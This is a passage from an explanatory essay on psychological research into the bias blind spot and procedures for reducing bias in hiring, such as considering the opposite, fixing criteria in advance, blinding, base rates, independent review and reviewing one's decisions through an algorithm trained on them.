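So people can learn both to admit bias and to judge better, but none of these studies shows that admitting bias improves judgement. To test that, researchers could give some people only the lesson on introspection and then measure how biased their decisions are.

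### Considering the opposite

Some procedures don't require people to admit that they are biased. For example, Ms. Green could ask herself whether she would have found the same answers arrogant if Mr. Clark had given them. This makes her consider a possibility she would otherwise ignore, and she can do it while still believing that she is fair.

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) asked students who supported or opposed the death penalty to read research on whether it deters murder. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second instruction did more to stop students from favouring research that supported their own side. Another experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result. The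 instruction to be fair probably did little because most students thought they were already being fair.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff (1997) had pairs of people try to settle a lawsuit over a road accident. People who learned about self-serving bias expected it in their opponent but didn't change their own forecast of what a judge would award. Asking people instead to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent.

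People have to think of the opposing reasons themselves, and this can go wrong. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently increased their hindsight bias. People apparently found it hard to think of so many and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was inevitable. Ms. Green may do better with one or two good questions than with a long list.

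### Fixing the criteria first

Suppose Mr. Clark scores 8 out of 10 for experience and 6 for legal writing, while Mr. Jones scores 6 and 8. If experience counts for 60 percent, Mr. Clark wins by 7.2 to 6.8. If writing counts for 60 percent, Mr. Jones wins by the same margin. Ms. Green could honestly defend either weighting, so she wouldn't feel biased when she chose the one that suited the candidate she liked.

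Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) found this kind of shift in experiments on hiring. Participants evaluated a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. They decided that the job required whatever strengths the man had, though they did not rate the woman's qualifications lower than his. For a professorship in women's studies, the shift favoured the woman. According to Pronin's chapter, the participants who were most confident in their objectivity were especially likely to discriminate against women who applied to be police chief.

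In another experiment, participants who committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex did not discriminate. Committing first kept them from redefining the job, even if they didn't realize they might have done so.

The procedure works only if the criteria are specific. If Ms. Green writes down "brilliance", she can still find it in whichever candidate she prefers. She can also skew the scores, or choose criteria that favour one group, such as an internship at a firm that has hired few Black students. A fixed list also makes it harder to give credit for a strength that nobody anticipated.

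### Hiding information

According to Chao (2016), in *Psychology: You Be the Judge*, Pronin considers limiting people's exposure to biasing information the most effective defence. A judge who never learns a candidate's race can't react to it. In the best-known example, musicians audition for orchestras behind a screen. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000) found that screens made women more likely to advance and to be hired, though they acknowledged that some of their estimates were imprecise and that one effect consistently went in the opposite direction.

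Forensic laboratories need a different version, because an examiner eventually has to see a suspect's sample to compare it. In sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues (2008) proposed for DNA evidence, the analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. This prevents the profile from influencing how the analyst reads an unclear sample.

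An experiment by Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) suggests that background information can have a large effect on forensic analysts' conclusions. In a real rape case, analysts who knew that another suspect had testified against a man concluded that his DNA could be part of a mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the background, to 17 analysts at a different laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original conclusion. Different standards at the two laboratories may explain part of the disagreement. The experiment also tested only leaving out background information, not the full procedure.

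A reader of Chao's article, Poss Parham, objected that people should consider all relevant information, and that someone has to decide without bias what to hide. Sequential unmasking addresses part of the objection because it delays the suspect's profile without discarding it. But whoever decides what is irrelevant can still be wrong, and a laboratory needs someone outside the analysis to withhold the information. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig et al., 2023) discusses using algorithms to conceal information that could make people's judgements less accurate, but people would still have to decide what the algorithm should conceal.

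Hiding information can also remove a deliberate advantage. When the Australian government's behavioural economics team (2017) tested applications with and without names on more than 2,000 public servants, women were about 3 percent more likely to reach the shortlist when their names were visible. Whether hiding the names made the process fairer depends on whether one thinks that advantage was justified. Ms. Green can mark writing samples without names, but she will learn Mr. Jones's race when she interviews him.

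### Using the record of similar people

Ms. Green could also ignore her own impression of how biased she is and ask how biased people like her usually are. In 2014 the consultancy Nextions sent law firm partners the same memo, which contained deliberate errors, but told some that its author was African American and others that he was Caucasian. The average rating was 3.2 out of 5 when the memo was attributed to an African-American author and 4.1 when it was attributed to a Caucasian one. Unless Ms. Green has evidence that she differs from these partners, she should assume that she would probably have rated the memo much as they did.

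From the comparison she can learn the direction and size of her bias, which she could not learn by examining herself. People can also predict their own feelings better by using other people's experiences. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Students who knew only how much another student had enjoyed a date with the same person predicted more accurately than students who had information about the person. The students had expected information about the person to lead to better predictions.

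In two of their studies, Epley and Dunning found that people readily used information about how others behave to predict a peer's behaviour, but were unwilling to use it to predict their own. A firm that relies on such base rates therefore has to build them into its procedure.

An average is also a poor way to correct a single decision. The gap of 0.9 on a five-point scale equals 18 points out of 100, and adding it to Mr. Jones's 72 would give him 90. But only 53 partners rated the memo, and they judged writing rather than an interview. Even an accurate average would correct an unusually fair partner too much and a very prejudiced one too little. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race. The firm can make better use of the base rate as a reason to hide names or set criteria in advance, even if every partner feels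 sure she doesn't need the safeguard.

### Review by someone with no stake

A reviewer with no stake in the outcome has one less source of bias, and judges the decision without the decision-maker's memories of having tried to be fair. Such outsiders can see what people miss in themselves. Pronin's chapter cites a study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross (1999) in which students' roommates made better predictions than the students did about how long the students' new romances would last. The students had enough information to make better forecasts, but they focused on the relationship's strengths.

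An independent reviewer's disagreement can flag most mistakes, but it doesn't show who is right. Suppose Ms. Green chooses the right candidate in 80 of 100 hirings, and a second partner, who decides separately, is right equally often. He will disagree with 16 of her 20 wrong choices, but also with 16 of her 80 right ones. She is right in half of these disagreements, so the firm needs a third opinion or better evidence to settle them.

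If the second partner shares her reaction to Black candidates, he will approve the same mistakes, even though he has no stake in the result. He also has his own blind spot, and may attribute every disagreement to her bias. Seeing her ratings before making his own may pull his towards them, so he should write down his judgement first, which takes more of his time than approving hers. The firm also has to give his opinion real weight, because people left to decide how much to use advice usually give it far less weight than they should.

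### One's own decisions, made by an algorithm

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms*, found a way for people to review their own decisions almost as outsiders. Participants made judgements that race, sex or age could influence, such as rating Airbnb listings, then assessed the bias in their own decisions or in those of an algorithm trained on their decisions. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions, even when these were the same as their own and the researchers paid them to answer honestly.

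Participants saw as much bias in the algorithm trained on their decisions as in the decisions of other people. This fits the introspection account, since people can't look inward for good intentions when they judge an algorithm. The participants with the largest blind spots were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

People were also more likely to correct biased decisions when they believed that an algorithm had made them. A firm could therefore train an algorithm on Ms. Green's past ratings and ask her to check its choices for bias.

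She might still blame the software and keep trusting herself. Seeing more bias in a set of decisions also doesn't prove that it is there. The algorithm could repeat her bias in every later hire if the firm used it to choose candidates rather than to examine past choices. It would also need many of her past ratings to learn from, and a partner who interviews a few candidates a year may not have made enough.
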